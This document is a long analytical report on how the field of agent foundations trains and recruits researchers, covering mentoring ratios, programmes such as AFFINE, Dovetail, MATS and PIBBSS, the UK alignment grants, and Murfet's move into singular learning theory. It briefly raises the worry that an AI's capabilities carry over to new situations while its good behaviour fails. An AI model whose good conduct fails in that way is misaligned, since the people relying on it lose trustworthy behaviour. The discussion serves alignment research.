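Raising the number of newcomers per senior researcher from two to four halves the attention each newcomer gets, but it still produces more senior researchers if each newcomer's chance of becoming one falls by less than half. At two per senior researcher, 20 newcomers with a 5% chance yield one new senior researcher a year. At four, 40 newcomers yield 1.6 a year if the chance falls to 4%, but only 0.4 if it falls to 1%, in which case the field would have done better with fewer newcomers.

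A mentor can help a newcomer in little time when their main contribution is an occasional warning that an idea has already been tried and failed. But a mentor often has to understand a project in detail before they can see that it is going wrong, and a mentor with too many projects may understand none of them well enough. Taking on more newcomers also leaves senior researchers less time for research that only they can do.

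### Evidence from the loss of professors

All this assumes that supervisors affect how well their students do. Good students might do equally well anywhere but choose eminent supervisors, in which case a shortage of mentors wouldn't matter much.

The economist Fabian Waldinger separated the two explanations in *Quality Matters* (2010). From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments, notably Göttingen and Berlin, lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. These losses had nothing to do with how promising the departments' students were. Waldinger compared the change in PhD students' careers at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. He estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, as measured by citations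 to their work, increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

These effects are large, and the method is much stronger than a simple comparison of good and bad departments. They support the premise that who teaches a newcomer matters, but are weaker evidence about how the teaching works, since an eminent professor can also recommend a student for a job or introduce them to the right people. Mathematics in the 1930s also had settled standards of proof and plenty of well-stated problems. Agent foundations lacks both, which could make a good mentor more valuable because there is less to learn from books. It could also reduce a mentor's value, since nobody can be sure which mentors are good.

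Waldinger's later *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) used the same dismissals to study established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. He found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, made them less productive. The dismissals seem to have harmed students much more than these established researchers.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that when eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the affected fields. Outsiders published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. This is a reason for caution about relying on a few senior researchers, since leading figures can evidently keep other approaches out of a field while they are alive. The concern is similar to Benson-Tilsen's worry about newcomers who defer too much,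 and it suggests that a field would benefit more from ten mentors with different views than from ten who agree.

### Peer teaching at AFFINE

Supervisors spend part of their time helping newcomers with judgement and part explaining things that other people could explain. Suppose half of the supervision in the invented field goes to explaining existing ideas, and newcomers learn to do that for each other. The ten senior researchers could then take on 40 newcomers a year without giving anyone less help with judgement. If 5% of newcomers still became successors, there would be two a year, twice as many as before.

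AFFINE tried something like this with 30 participants at a chateau in Hostačov, Czechia, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had worked under Benson-Tilsen in a 2024 fellowship. Most participants had a substantial background in science or mathematics, but their knowledge of alignment varied widely. The call for applications, AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, said the organisers aimed for learning and debate rather than new research.

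Participants were to choose a topic from a list, read about and discuss it until they understood it, and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one. An app collected reading material and let participants mark topics they were willing to explain, so anyone stuck on a concept could book a session with another participant. The organisers held talks and workshops on four days of the week and left two for activities that the participants proposed. The organisers concluded that participants gained most of their expertise from each other.

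The original plan put participants into fixed groups of three to five from the second week. Linda Linsefors, who has run the training programme AI Safety Camp, thought this was a mistake. One of the organisers, who goes by plex, agreed that people who come to learn benefit from mixing, because they can teach what they have just learned to someone new. Fixed groups make more sense for people trying to finish a project together.

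#### The order to stop

AFFINE's organisers found it surprisingly hard to stop people from working for results. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output or on the number of concepts they learned, but participants didn't believe it. The proposal had included showcases where participants would present what they had learned, and Benson-Tilsen had warned that these could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question they had thought about for a long time and could not answer.

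An attendee commented on the AFFINE organisers' retrospective that, about halfway through the event, the organisers called a compulsory session and told everyone to stop, because participants were concentrating far too much on legible output (work whose value an outsider can judge quickly) and too little on alignment itself. The attendee was very impressed and had never heard of another event doing this. The organisers' own view is that stating the goal directly worked better than any clever system of incentives. They told participants that they were there for ambitious theory and only had to look in the right kind of direction.

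The order probably did change how people spent their time. As evidence, AFFINE cites how often participants filled and refilled the whiteboards when they could have been reading or writing papers, though it admits that it cannot measure whether people thought more freely. A full whiteboard can come from a breakthrough or from a pleasant conversation that leads nowhere. Someone who gives up legible output needs another way to tell these apart, such as a colleague who looks for flaws in the idea.

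#### What the ratings can show

About a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people they had met there, and had followed through on most of the plans they made. AFFINE warned against taking such numbers too seriously.

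The scores are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and considered it worthwhile. The number of continuing contacts is more useful because it measures something participants did, and collaboration was one of AFFINE's aims. But the 8.6 measures how much people's views changed, and someone who adopted a false belief could give the same score as someone who came to understand the problem. A "long-term" effect on productivity is also a forecast after only a month.

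There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the ratings how much participants would have learned from a month of reading at home or from another programme. People who give up a month to live in a chateau with others who share their interests are likely to rate it well, whatever they learn. AFFINE's public retrospective also doesn't give the number of respondents, and the least satisfied participants are often the least likely to reply.

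A better test would not be very expensive. Demand was high enough that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, offered remote places as well. With more suitable applicants than in-person places, the organisers could draw lots among the borderline cases. Six months later, they could give those admitted and those turned away the same flawed alignment proposals to criticise, and have researchers who don't know who attended judge the criticisms. With 30 places, the test would detect only a large effect, but AFFINE hopes for one.

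#### How much mentoring it saved

The organisers adopted peer teaching partly because there are so few good mentors. Yet according to the retrospective, the seminar had 19 mentors for 30 participants, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo. Some mentors stayed only briefly or spoke remotely, and not all of them work in agent foundations, but that was still a lot of senior people for one month. Peer teaching may have reduced the hours each mentor had to give, but the seminar didn't show that it can work without mentors.

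Peer teaching also works best for material that somebody in the group already understands. Before the seminar, Mayer objected that the proposal had no model of the skills that make someone good at alignment research, such as noticing one's own confusion and persisting when there is no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about these skills and would work hard to pass them on, but that people first had to understand the problem. Even then, he expected that most participants would not acquire the skills.

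Bagiński's plan left much of this training to a further 11-month fellowship for about ten of the participants. After the seminar, the fellowship was still only a plan. Benson-Tilsen had recommended funding at least a minimal version of it, because some of what people learn in a month might go to waste without longer support. So AFFINE has tested the part of its design meant to help people understand the problem, but hardly any of the part meant to teach them to do research.

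Some of the 30 participants were interested in governance or public communication and never intended to become researchers. The organisers first saw this as a flaw, but changed their minds when these participants said AFFINE had been much more useful than governance events. They now want to invite such people deliberately. This could be a good use of places, but it lowers the number of future researchers a seminar can produce. At the invented rate of 5%, even 30 would-be researchers would yield only one or two senior ones, years later.

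#### The next seminar

AFFINE plans to state its purpose more clearly from the start and begin the curriculum with the hard problems and where existing models fall short. It wants to schedule less, leave more time for whiteboard discussion, and add workshops on skills such as builder-breaker. The app would match people by how they understand a subject instead of which articles they have read. Each participant would also have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance. This last change could fix a real weakness, but it would make the seminar depend more on mentors.

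A fundraising page that AFFINE published in June 2026 dates the second seminar to January, while the retrospective gives the end of 2026 as the earliest possible date. The organisers also planned to study Wentworth's training programme and MIRI's old workshops, and were discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. No call for applications to the second seminar seems to have appeared since.

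### One-to-one supervision

#### Dovetail

Altair, an independent researcher, has tried the more traditional arrangement on a small scale. In September 2024 he advertised *Work with me on agent foundations*, a paid fellowship in which the successful applicant could be anything from his intern to his adviser. Dovetail, the research group that grew out of it, received 14 applications. Altair interviewed four people and accepted three, and a fourth member joined from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics and others because they knew too much for him to help them.

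The fellowship lasted three months, and Altair extended it by another four. In the first three months, the fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two that set out ideas they had not yet formalised. They produced no papers because, in Altair's view, they did not yet have results to put in one. He estimated that bringing people up to speed takes about three months, the full length of the original fellowship.

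Altair let everyone choose the project that interested them most, so his four fellows worked on four different projects. He could not keep up with the technical side of all of them, even some he had suggested himself, and he thought this made him less useful. The fellows also collaborated less than they might have. He concluded that some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project, and that all the fellows should have presented their work to each other after a few weeks. The limit was how many different problems one mentor could follow, so two fellows working on the same problem would have taken him less effort and could have helped each other.

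Altair acknowledged that after three years of research he had not produced a result, and that he was unsure how good he was at mathematics or at leading a group. He may still be a good mentor, since he found that fellows valued his experience of working life and nearly all their feedback was positive. But someone with a long record of results might be better at steering people away from dead ends. When a field has few such people, slightly more experienced people end up supervising the newcomers.

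Dovetail then changed its format. Its next call (Dovetail, 2025) offered ten weeks in a group of roughly four to six people, led by Altair and a second leader, Alfred Harwood. They planned two to five individual and group meetings a week and asked for a write-up at the end. The leaders treated the ten weeks as an extended trial of working together. They expected results to take longer, so some fellows could stay for a year. Dovetail has continued with *Research Fellowship (2026)*, another ten-week round for applicants based in the UK.

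Dovetail's suggested projects for 2025 included some well-defined tasks. One started from a published theorem that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain large set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Dovetail wanted someone to prove the same thing for a more plausible set of goals. For a later cohort's presentations, Dovetail announced a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and environments they can only partly observe. Extending a known theorem gives a newcomer a realistic chance of a result, and someone else has already made the hardest judgement, which is what to prove.

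#### Theory streams in MATS

MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, works on a far larger scale. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or about 1.2 fellows per mentor, and with its first autumn cohort the program moved to three ten-week fellowships a year (MATS, 2026). MATS has grown by finding more mentors, which it can do because it covers all of AI safety and can recruit from large AI companies, but theory has no comparable supply of mentors.

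Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, mentors one of the MATS streams that include agent foundations. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, he spends one to two hours a week one-on-one with each fellow, or 10 to 20 hours over ten weeks. One fellow's project modeled a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with interests that only partly agree. Another started from results about programs that cooperate once they can prove the other will, and extended them to cases where the other's cooperation is only probable.

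Wentworth also ran a stream. Mayer considered him the only person he knew who had thought seriously about how to train alignment researchers and then tried it on a fairly large scale. Mayer thought Wentworth got a lot right but taught only a fraction of the necessary skills.

The effectiveness of these streams is hard to judge because MATS's published outcomes mostly combine theory with everything else. In a four-month extension in 2024, 75% of MATS scholars published a paper, a forum post or code. A later survey of alumni had 123 respondents, but answering was voluntary and successful alumni were more likely to respond. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* relies on people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. *Why I funded PIBBSS* puts basic research at about half of the technical work MATS supports, but this includes interpretability and tests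 of AI models as well as agent foundations.

Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher who later mentored at AFFINE, worried about what MATS teaches because he often had the impression that its graduates had not even heard the basic argument for why alignment might be hard. This is one person's impression from conversations, and many MATS fellows do work that doesn't depend on that argument. If his impression is accurate, though, a larger MATS would do little for agent foundations unless the theory streams grew with it.

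#### Refine

Adam Shimi ran Refine at the alignment company Conjecture in 2022 to find new research directions instead of adding people to existing ones. The program paid a handful of aspiring researchers for three months to develop their own conceptual approaches to alignment. Conjecture did not run a second cohort.

One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded the agent foundations organisation Orthogonal. Two of AFFINE's core organisers, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, came from Orthogonal. A programme that looks like a failure after three months can therefore have effects years later through a single person. But one case is weak evidence, especially since Leake might have founded Orthogonal anyway.

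| Programme | Intake | Length | Supervision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 | 1 month | Peer teaching and 19 mentors, some temporary | No new research expected |
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | 4 | 3 months, plus a 4-month extension | One mentor | 8 posts in the first 3 months, 2 with small original results |
| Dovetail, 2025 call | About 4–6 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | Two leaders, regular one-to-ones | A write-up from each fellow |
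| MATS, Ngo's stream | No figure | 10 weeks | 1–2 hours a week per fellow | No separate figure |
| Refine, 2022 | A handful | 3 months | One organiser | No comparable figure |

None of these programmes seems to have published how many of its participants stayed in agent foundations. The invented example depends most on this number, and its 5% figure could easily be several times too high or too low. The programmes could collect the real figure with little more than a yearly email to every former participant.

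### How long newcomers should expect to need

In his research agenda, Altair declined to promise results by any date, but he used a PhD as a rough guide. He expected to spend the first two years mostly learning, to have enough for a paper by the end of the third, and to have substantial results, possibly negative ones, after six. He started at the beginning of 2022 and said in early 2025 that he had not produced a result, which puts him somewhat behind even this slow schedule.

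Benson-Tilsen thinks learning to approach the core problems probably takes several years, with little feedback along the way. He tells newcomers that they may not be suited to the work and that it is fine to decide against it. He considers deciding against the work healthier than taking a job on a related problem and pretending that it addresses the core problems.

Short programmes cover only the beginning of this training. Dovetail's 2025 call estimated that getting a sense of the research problems takes about six weeks, half of Altair's earlier estimate. The two estimates may be closer than they seem, because the first four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours in total by mid-February 2025, or 250 hours each, roughly six weeks of full-time work. After those six weeks, a ten-week fellowship leaves about a month for research, and it would take 31 such fellowships to fill six years.

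The delay also slows the growth of the field. If nobody leaves and newcomers become senior researchers immediately, the ten seniors in the example increase by 10% a year and double in about seven years. If training takes six years, this year's new senior researchers come from the smaller group that was supervising six years ago:

$$S_{t+6} = S_{t+5} + 0.1\,S_t.$$

Long-run growth falls to about 7% a year, and doubling takes about ten years.

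Someone who starts at the beginning of 2027 and keeps to Altair's schedule will have enough material for a first paper at the end of 2029 and a body of work at the end of 2032. Anyone who accepts Jack Clark's early forecast has little reason to expect much from this newcomer. If the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is right about 2050, the newcomer could spend most of a career as a senior researcher and train several successors. A field that is unsure which forecast to believe has a good reason to look for people who need less training. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship, fellows further along in their careers produced more sophisticated and complete work.

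## Recruiting experienced researchers from other disciplines

Someone who has spent ten years choosing problems in physics or mathematics should need less training in judgement than a new graduate. They still have to learn what alignment researchers worry about, but they can learn much of that by reading and talking to each other. In the 2023 dialogue on strengthening the field, Matt MacDermott suggested a way to recruit such people that would take hardly any of senior researchers' time.

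### Reverse MATS

MacDermott noticed that alignment has many junior people who have read widely but have no mentor. Other disciplines have many experienced researchers who know nothing about alignment and will never attend a training programme on it. MATS sends junior people to learn from senior alignment researchers, and MacDermott wanted to send them to senior researchers in other disciplines. He called this idea Reverse MATS (originally Anti-MATS).

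An organiser would first find an academic, perhaps in information theory or complexity science, whose methods might apply to alignment. A junior person who knows the alignment literature would then join the academic as a research assistant, and the two would look for a problem the academic's methods could help with. If they found one, they might build a new research agenda around it. If not, the field would have lost a few months of one junior person's time.

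The assistant is there to catch errors that every insider knows but an outsider may miss. For example, an economist might design a payment scheme that makes honesty the best policy for any AI that wants reward. Someone who has read the alignment literature would ask why a system trained with rewards should end up wanting them. MacDermott worried that a busy academic could overlook a point like this and build a whole research agenda on the mistake.

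Nora Ammann agreed that the field should bring in senior people, but she doubted that the junior partner was the key part. She was more concerned with how the right academics would hear about the programme and why they would join. They would first need enough contact with the questions to see how their expertise applied. She saw a junior assistant as only one possible way to provide that, alongside introductory reading, retreats and a group of peers making the same move.

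Their concerns apply at different stages, since an assistant can only correct an academic who has already agreed to work on alignment. MacDermott thought it best to approach people one by one, starting with those who worked on something obviously related or already knew someone in alignment. He expected cold approaches to be much harder, partly because he knew of no introduction to the subject that looked respectable enough for an academic to use to justify a project. John Wentworth replied that he had given roughly the right talk to artificial life researchers that summer. Nobody seemed to have recorded it, so PIBBSS arranged for him to give it again online.

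One reader was disappointed that the dialogue covered programmes much more than technical problems. They saw unwarranted helplessness in looking for newcomers with totally new agendas before saying which problems were interesting. This is also a practical difficulty for Reverse MATS, because an organiser trying to interest a busy professor needs a problem to show them.

### What to look for in a recruit

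Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits to care about alignment itself, so that they don't drift into making AI more capable or relabel a favourite subject as "alignment". He also wanted them to expect alignment to require conceptual progress as well as experiments. And they had to have accepted the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones. He found that researchers in AI departments surprisingly often had not accepted it. Another participant in the discussion found this understandable, because someone who spent a career improving performance on one language task, then saw GPT-4 do it better from a three-sentence prompt, has little reason to like large models.

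These requirements rule out most people. If one academic in five met each of them, and the three were unrelated, fewer than one in a hundred would meet all three. But recruits don't have to meet all three at the start, since an academic can come to care about alignment after learning more about it.

Gietelink Oldenziel also claimed that recruiters win academics over with ideas rather than money. Academics have spent years developing very specific skills, so a recruiter has to convince them that a problem is tractable, interesting and suited to those skills. He thought that at least 90% of academic science was irrelevant or bad, and that small groups who build up expertise over many years make much of the progress. Outsiders find such groups hard to judge, so he wanted to fund a wide range of them, as a venture capitalist would. The 90% figure is a guess, but if it is right, offering money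 alone would mostly attract the wrong academics.

### The UK's alignment grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since offered academics large grants through the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 and by the 10 September deadline had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 for a total of £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000.

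So money can certainly get academics to apply, but AISI also offered them ideas. Its *Our priority research areas* set out the problems as questions for particular disciplines and advised readers to skip to their own, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* called for researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". This is much what Gietelink Oldenziel recommended, so we can't tell from the response which part of the offer mattered. It would help to know how many of the 800 applicants were new to alignment, but the announcement doesn't include that figure.

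It also doesn't include a count of projects on foundational theory. The funded fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but a mathematician can work on foundations or on something quite applied. AISI described three projects in detail:

- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.
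- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are modelling how an AI's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences, and what changes when designers make it deliberately forget things.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

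The economists' project is the closest to agent foundations, because the theory of incentives is about agents with goals. Both university teams are using methods they already knew, as one would expect if academics choose problems that suit their skills.

A grant may matter more for keeping academics than for attracting them. It pays for students and computing time, and gives a professor a reason to work on a subject that colleagues may find odd. When AISI announced the awards, it said the next round would open in summer 2026. It later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who changed subject for the first grant may therefore have to find the next one elsewhere or return to their old subject.

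### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has tested more directly whether outsiders can do this kind of research. For its first summer fellowship, in 2022, it accepted 20 of 121 applicants from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy, physics and biology. Six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and ten knew of it but had not encountered the technical discussion. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group, then three months on a project with a mentor from alignment research, for $3,000 a month.

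The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 fellows, some of whom changed careers or research direction. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

About five fellows worked on agent foundations. Their projects and those on complex systems and digital minds made valuable progress more consistently than projects that applied ideas from other disciplines to modern machine learning. The organisers attributed this to shared vocabulary. A decision theorist and an agent foundations researcher already have many concepts in common, whereas an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first work out which features of evolution correspond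 to which features of training, and may also need to learn machine learning.

This is good news for agent foundations because it suggests that outsiders have less to learn before they can contribute. However, the organisers were assessing their own programme, and only about half the projects in even the more successful group gained momentum. Conceptual work can also look promising for a long time because it rarely fails as clearly as an experiment does.

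For the 2023 fellowship, PIBBSS took 18 people with about three more years of research experience on average, typically late-stage PhD students or postdocs. At least six worked on recognisable agent foundations questions. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can change their own utility functions. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that lets an agent choose a policy before it has worked out all the relevant logical facts. He found one that had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. One mentor reported that a fellow taught them a theorem connecting two conditions on an agent, roughly that it sees no reason to change how it makes decisions and that it sticks to its earlier plans.

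The organisers believed that the programme led more fellows to move into AI risk research than it had in 2022, but they didn't give a number. If one in six of the fellows who worked on agent foundations stayed in the field, a cohort like this would add one researcher a year.

$3,000 a month is unlikely to be the main attraction for someone with a doctorate, which fits Gietelink Oldenziel's claim. But PhD students and postdocs are still choosing a direction, while MacDermott had in mind established academics, who have more to give up and are less likely to apply to a fellowship.

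### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet was such an academic, and MacDermott cited him as an easy case. Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry and related subjects, most recently at the University of Melbourne. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), he recalls becoming interested in deep learning after the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how AI performance improves with scale. He then returned to a book by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which he had put aside because it seemed too strange to be true.

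Gietelink Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask whether Watanabe's theory could help with alignment. Murfet missed the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet said no. He could follow Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's work, but it seemed far from the statistics he knew. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and talking to others, in particular his former master's student Matt Farrugia-Roberts, who cared about alignment more than anyone else around Murfet. By mid-2023 Murfet had outlined a research agenda, which he developed with Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several students.

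Murfet did mathematics because he liked to think he was adding a brick to a wall people had been building for centuries. He also switched because he found it hard to carry on as before once he expected machines to do the same work in seconds for a few cents. He doesn't mention a grant among his reasons for switching.

#### What the theory measures

A neural network's loss measures its errors. Many settings of the network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, and singular learning theory studies how freely the parameters can vary without changing that behaviour. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, only one setting is perfect, and the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting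 example of $(u+v)^2$. A change in $u$ can then cancel a change in $v$, so the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by a factor of only 10.

In general, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, the volume of good settings shrinks in proportion to

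$$\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A low $\lambda$ means that the data pin down few of the parameters, so the solution is simple in a precise sense.

Watanabe showed that an ideal Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples favours solutions for which

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

is small, where $L$ is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has $L=0.11$ and $\lambda=10$, while a complex one has $L=0.10$ and $\lambda=60$. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 55,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Murfet thought that real networks might also develop in stages, somewhat as embryos do, and that researchers could detect these stages by measuring $\lambda$ during training.

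Murfet hoped this would help with a problem Nate Soares had described, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. Arithmetic and planning explain much of a model's training data, so the model may learn them more deeply than the conduct developers add later. When circumstances change, the shallower patterns may fail first. A theory that could distinguish deep from shallow structure would show which parts of a model to trust. In 2024 Murfet said this explanation was a motivating story without much support yet.

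#### What came of it

Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the nonprofit Timaeus in October 2023 to pursue the agenda. By early 2025, Timaeus had grown from four people with $145,000 to eight with about $2.5 million for the year. Murfet left academia to become its director of research, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

In work with the University of Melbourne and others, Timaeus found that small language models learn in stages, and that changes in $\lambda$ can reveal a stage even when the loss doesn't. In another experiment, networks trained on an intermediate number of regression tasks first learned a general method, then replaced it with memorised solutions. With many tasks, they kept the general method because memorising had become too complex. Watanabe's formula describes this kind of trade-off.

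However, the theory applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Guillaume Corlouer studied this difference in his 2023 PIBBSS project, using models with only one or two parameters. Gradient descent sometimes behaved as the theory predicts, but at other times seemed to get stuck where, according to the theory, it shouldn't.

Later work moved from observing structure to controlling it. *Patterning* (2026) describes experiments in which changes to a small language model's training data sped up or delayed the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns. In a bracket-matching task, similar changes determined which of two algorithms the model learned. This is close to what Murfet wanted, but on a very small scale.

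Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the theory on a model with a billion parameters. They disabled or altered components of the model to find which ones it uses to match brackets. They then compared each component's importance with the geometry around its parameters at 154 points in training. Changes in the two were moderately correlated (the median was 0.51), but largely because of a trend across the whole model. The comparison also used an older, simpler measure of curvature, so it is weak evidence for the newer theory.

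They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$, which samples parameter settings near the trained ones. With standard choices, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed what the model predicted. Restricting the samples enough to prevent this left almost no information from the data. Timaeus had written in its review of 2024 that scaling to billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about tractability. The new result is a reason to doubt that claim, although it comes from one skill in one model.

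The recruitment clearly succeeded. A few persistent emails led to a new research programme, a funded organisation and methods that other universities now test. The programme's value for safety is much less certain, and Timaeus acknowledged that validating the science did not show it would make AI safer. The programme also studies how networks learn, which is part of agent foundations only in the broad sense. A field that recruits people for their methods has to accept some agendas like this.

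Murfet came to the field because of ideas, and funding then paid for a team around him. But this is one case, and people remember it because the approach worked. Nobody has published how many other academics received similar emails.

### Old interests under a new name

Gietelink Oldenziel thought that researchers who relabel their existing interests as alignment do almost as much harm as those who work on capabilities. Large grants make relabeling more tempting. A physicist who has always studied a certain kind of equation can add a paragraph about AI safety to a proposal and carry on as before. This need not be dishonest, since people easily persuade themselves that their own subject is important.

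The best evidence that Murfet wasn't just relabeling his existing research as alignment work is his first answer, which was that his theory was no use. Someone looking for a new label would hardly have said that. From the outside, he could look like an example of relabeling because he admits that he cared about singular learning theory before he cared about alignment, and he still works on it.

Existing programmes have several safeguards. PIBBSS asked its 2023 fellows for three reports, each with an explanation of how the work would reduce risk and a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and asked why. After 2022, its organisers planned to be more careful about applicants with conflicting incentives, because some fellows had held back ideas to turn them into academic papers. AISI had shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a research sponsor for four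 weeks. It pays grants monthly in arrears and can provide an alignment expert for grantees to consult throughout.

Paying in arrears ensures that people do the work they promised, but not that it is the right work. A good writer can make a convincing case for the impact of almost any project. The sponsor and the expert are more useful because they can ask awkward questions before the academic has invested much. MacDermott's assistant would do the same, but a junior assistant may find it harder to question a famous professor who is also their boss. One remedy would be to pay for a short initial study in which "my methods don't help" counts as a successful result.

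Sincere recruits could still do harm by making AI more capable. Murfet told AXRP that he had no systematic way to weigh this risk. He worried most about a future in which AI progress stalls until someone understands learning better, since his theory might then supply the missing insight. In an online comment, he argued for recruiting academics anyway, because many people with the skills for technical alignment work could also work on capabilities, and they will publish something either way. He also thought alignment research was unlikely to speed up by several orders of magnitude without a significant number of existing academics.

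### Has anyone tried Reverse MATS?

Nobody seems to have run Reverse MATS as MacDermott described it. After its 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS considered pairing fellows with junior AI researchers, mainly to save mentors' time, but its 2023 fellows either had mentors from alignment or worked alone. The table compares the proposal with the nearest alternatives.

| Arrangement | Outsider | Partner who knows alignment | First contact |
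|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse MATS (proposed) | Established academic | Junior research assistant | Organiser approaches the academic |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | Typically a late-stage PhD student or postdoc | Alignment researcher as mentor | Application |
| AISI grants | Researchers from many fields | Expert at AISI | Application |
| Murfet | Established mathematician | A doctoral student and a former master's student, informally | Email from the doctoral student |

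Murfet's case is the closest, and it gives some support to both MacDermott and Ammann. Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London when Timaeus began, so a junior person who knew alignment helped a senior one find a connection. But neither he nor Farrugia-Roberts was there as a paid assistant, and Murfet changed his mind only after a long conversation among several people.

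The dialogue's participants were discussing what they would do with two staff and $500,000, which would be enough for a trial. If an assistant costs $5,000 a month, ten six-month placements would cost $300,000. Even if each placement had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a worthwhile agenda, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten did. The organisers would need 29 placements, costing $870,000, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

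## Shared vocabulary and common knowledge

Recruits from other disciplines bring their own vocabulary. Economists and biologists mean different things by "agent", and people who have spent years in agent foundations also disagree about its meaning. For example, a thermostat that switches a heater on when the room is colder than 20 °C and off when it is warmer is an agent under some definitions but not others.

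### Three verdicts on a thermostat

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In their framework, an agent is any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. They put no limit on how the rule works. It could be a person pressing buttons, or a program that prints the digits of a number whatever it observes. They then gave every agent $\pi$ a score,

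$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The sum covers every computable environment $\mu$ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

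The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment.

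They didn't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat is an agent under their definition because it follows a rule for turning observations into actions. Its score must be very low because it never learns which environment it is in. It does well in one that rewards heating when it is cold, but badly in an almost equally simple one that rewards the opposite.

Other researchers still dispute the weights in the formula, and different weights could change how the same agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

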